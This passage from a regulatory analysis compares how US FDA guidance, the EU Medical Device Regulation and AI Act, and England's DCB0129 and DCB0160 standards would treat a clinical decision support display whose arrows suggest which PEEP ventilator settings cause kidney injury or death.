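The main rules in the United States, the European Union and England can require a manufacturer to provide evidence about what its software is for and how it could cause harm, but none specifically requires proof that an edge displayed as causal represents a causal relationship.

In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance whose current version dates from 29 January 2026. Unlike the law, the guidance is not binding. To be exempt, software must meet all four criteria in the table.

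| Criterion for exemption | How it applies to the PEEP display |
|---|---|
| It does not analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from monitoring equipment | Doubtful, because cDEEP analyses repeated readings from monitors and ventilators |
| It displays or analyses medical information | Blood results and single vital signs qualify |
| It supports a professional's decision without replacing or directing it | Doubtful for a 24-hour forecast, and worse if the display tells doctors to lower PEEP |
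| It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation | Fails if the decision is time-critical |

FDA distinguishes occasional vital signs from continuous or repeated measurements, which form a pattern, but accepts that there is a continuum between them. cDEEP's 14 days of bedside monitor readings look more like a pattern than a spot check, although a manufacturer could argue otherwise because cDEEP keeps only one value every two hours.

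The 24-hour forecast is a clearer problem. cDEEP makes 24-hour predictions of kidney injury and death, which would very probably make it a device. FDA gives the example of software that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack or similar event from ordinary medical information. FDA does not intend to regulate this software if it meets the other criteria, but the same software remains a device if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours.

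Independent review means that a professional can understand the reasons for a recommendation and rely mainly on their own judgement. The FDA recommends a plain-language account of the data, the method and the validation results, along with any missing or unexpected values for the patient. It also advises putting the most relevant information first to avoid overload, which is consistent with the experiments on short causal diagrams. The FDA considers that software for "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision" can't meet the independent review criterion, because the user is unlikely to have time to review the recommendation. It adds that people rely too heavily on automated advice when they are in a hurry.

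An earlier version of FDA's guidance treated urgency as part of the criterion about supporting a decision. The law firm Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that FDA moved urgency to the criterion on independent review but still did not define "time-critical". A doctor deciding on PEEP may have minutes or most of a day, depending on the patient.

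Even a doctor with plenty of time could not check the causal claim at the bedside. They could see that the patient's PEEP is 14 and that the model associates high PEEP with kidney injury. To tell whether that association arose because sicker patients in the training data were given higher PEEP, they would need the manufacturer to explain which reasons for treatment were missing from the data.

If the display is a medical device, FDA's requirements depend on its intended use and risk. A manufacturer that sells cDEEP as a warning system would presumably need to show that the warnings are safe and effective. If it also claimed that the arrows show which ventilator settings to change, it would need evidence for that claim. The difficult case is a product labelled only as a warning system, but with arrows that users could read as showing which settings to change.

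### European and English duties

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (2017/745) puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher. The class rises to IIb if a decision based on the software could cause a serious deterioration in health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A wrong PEEP setting can kill, so a display meant to guide that setting could fall into class III. In all three classes, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the device or the manufacturer's quality system before sale.

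The manufacturer also needs clinical evidence that the device performs as intended and that its benefits outweigh its risks. Article 7, which comes closest to regulating the arrow itself, forbids labels, instructions and advertising that mislead users by claiming properties a device doesn't have. A manufacturer might break this rule by calling an arrow causal when it has only shown a predictive link, though the regulation sets no particular test for causation.

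The EU's AI Act (2024/1689) classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs a notified body's assessment. Manufacturers will have to manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep logs, and give users enough information to interpret the output. They must also design for human oversight, which includes helping users stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on AI. The Act passed in 2024 with these duties due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 August 2028 at the latest. As of December 2026, they do not yet apply under either date, though the Medical Device Regulation already does. The Act's duties would make the PEEP display's data and limitations easier to examine, but they do not require a test of whether its arrows are causal.

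England has two clinical safety standards for health software, in addition to UK law on medical devices. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the health organisations that install and use the software. Both require a hazard log, a clinical safety case report, and a clinical safety officer who is a registered health professional. By contrast, Thomas and colleagues found no apparent US government requirement for a hazard analysis of decision support.

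Under DCB0129, the manufacturer of the PEEP display would have to consider the hazard that a doctor lowers the pressure because of a false arrow and the patient's oxygen falls. It might respond by relabelling the arrow "helps predict" or by removing it. Under DCB0160, the hospital would assess the same hazard for its own staff and patients, including whether an experienced doctor is available at night to question the display. Neither standard requires a trial of PEEP. A manufacturer could satisfy both without knowing whether the arrow is causal, as long as it treated the possibility of a false arrow as a hazard and reduced the risk to an acceptable level.
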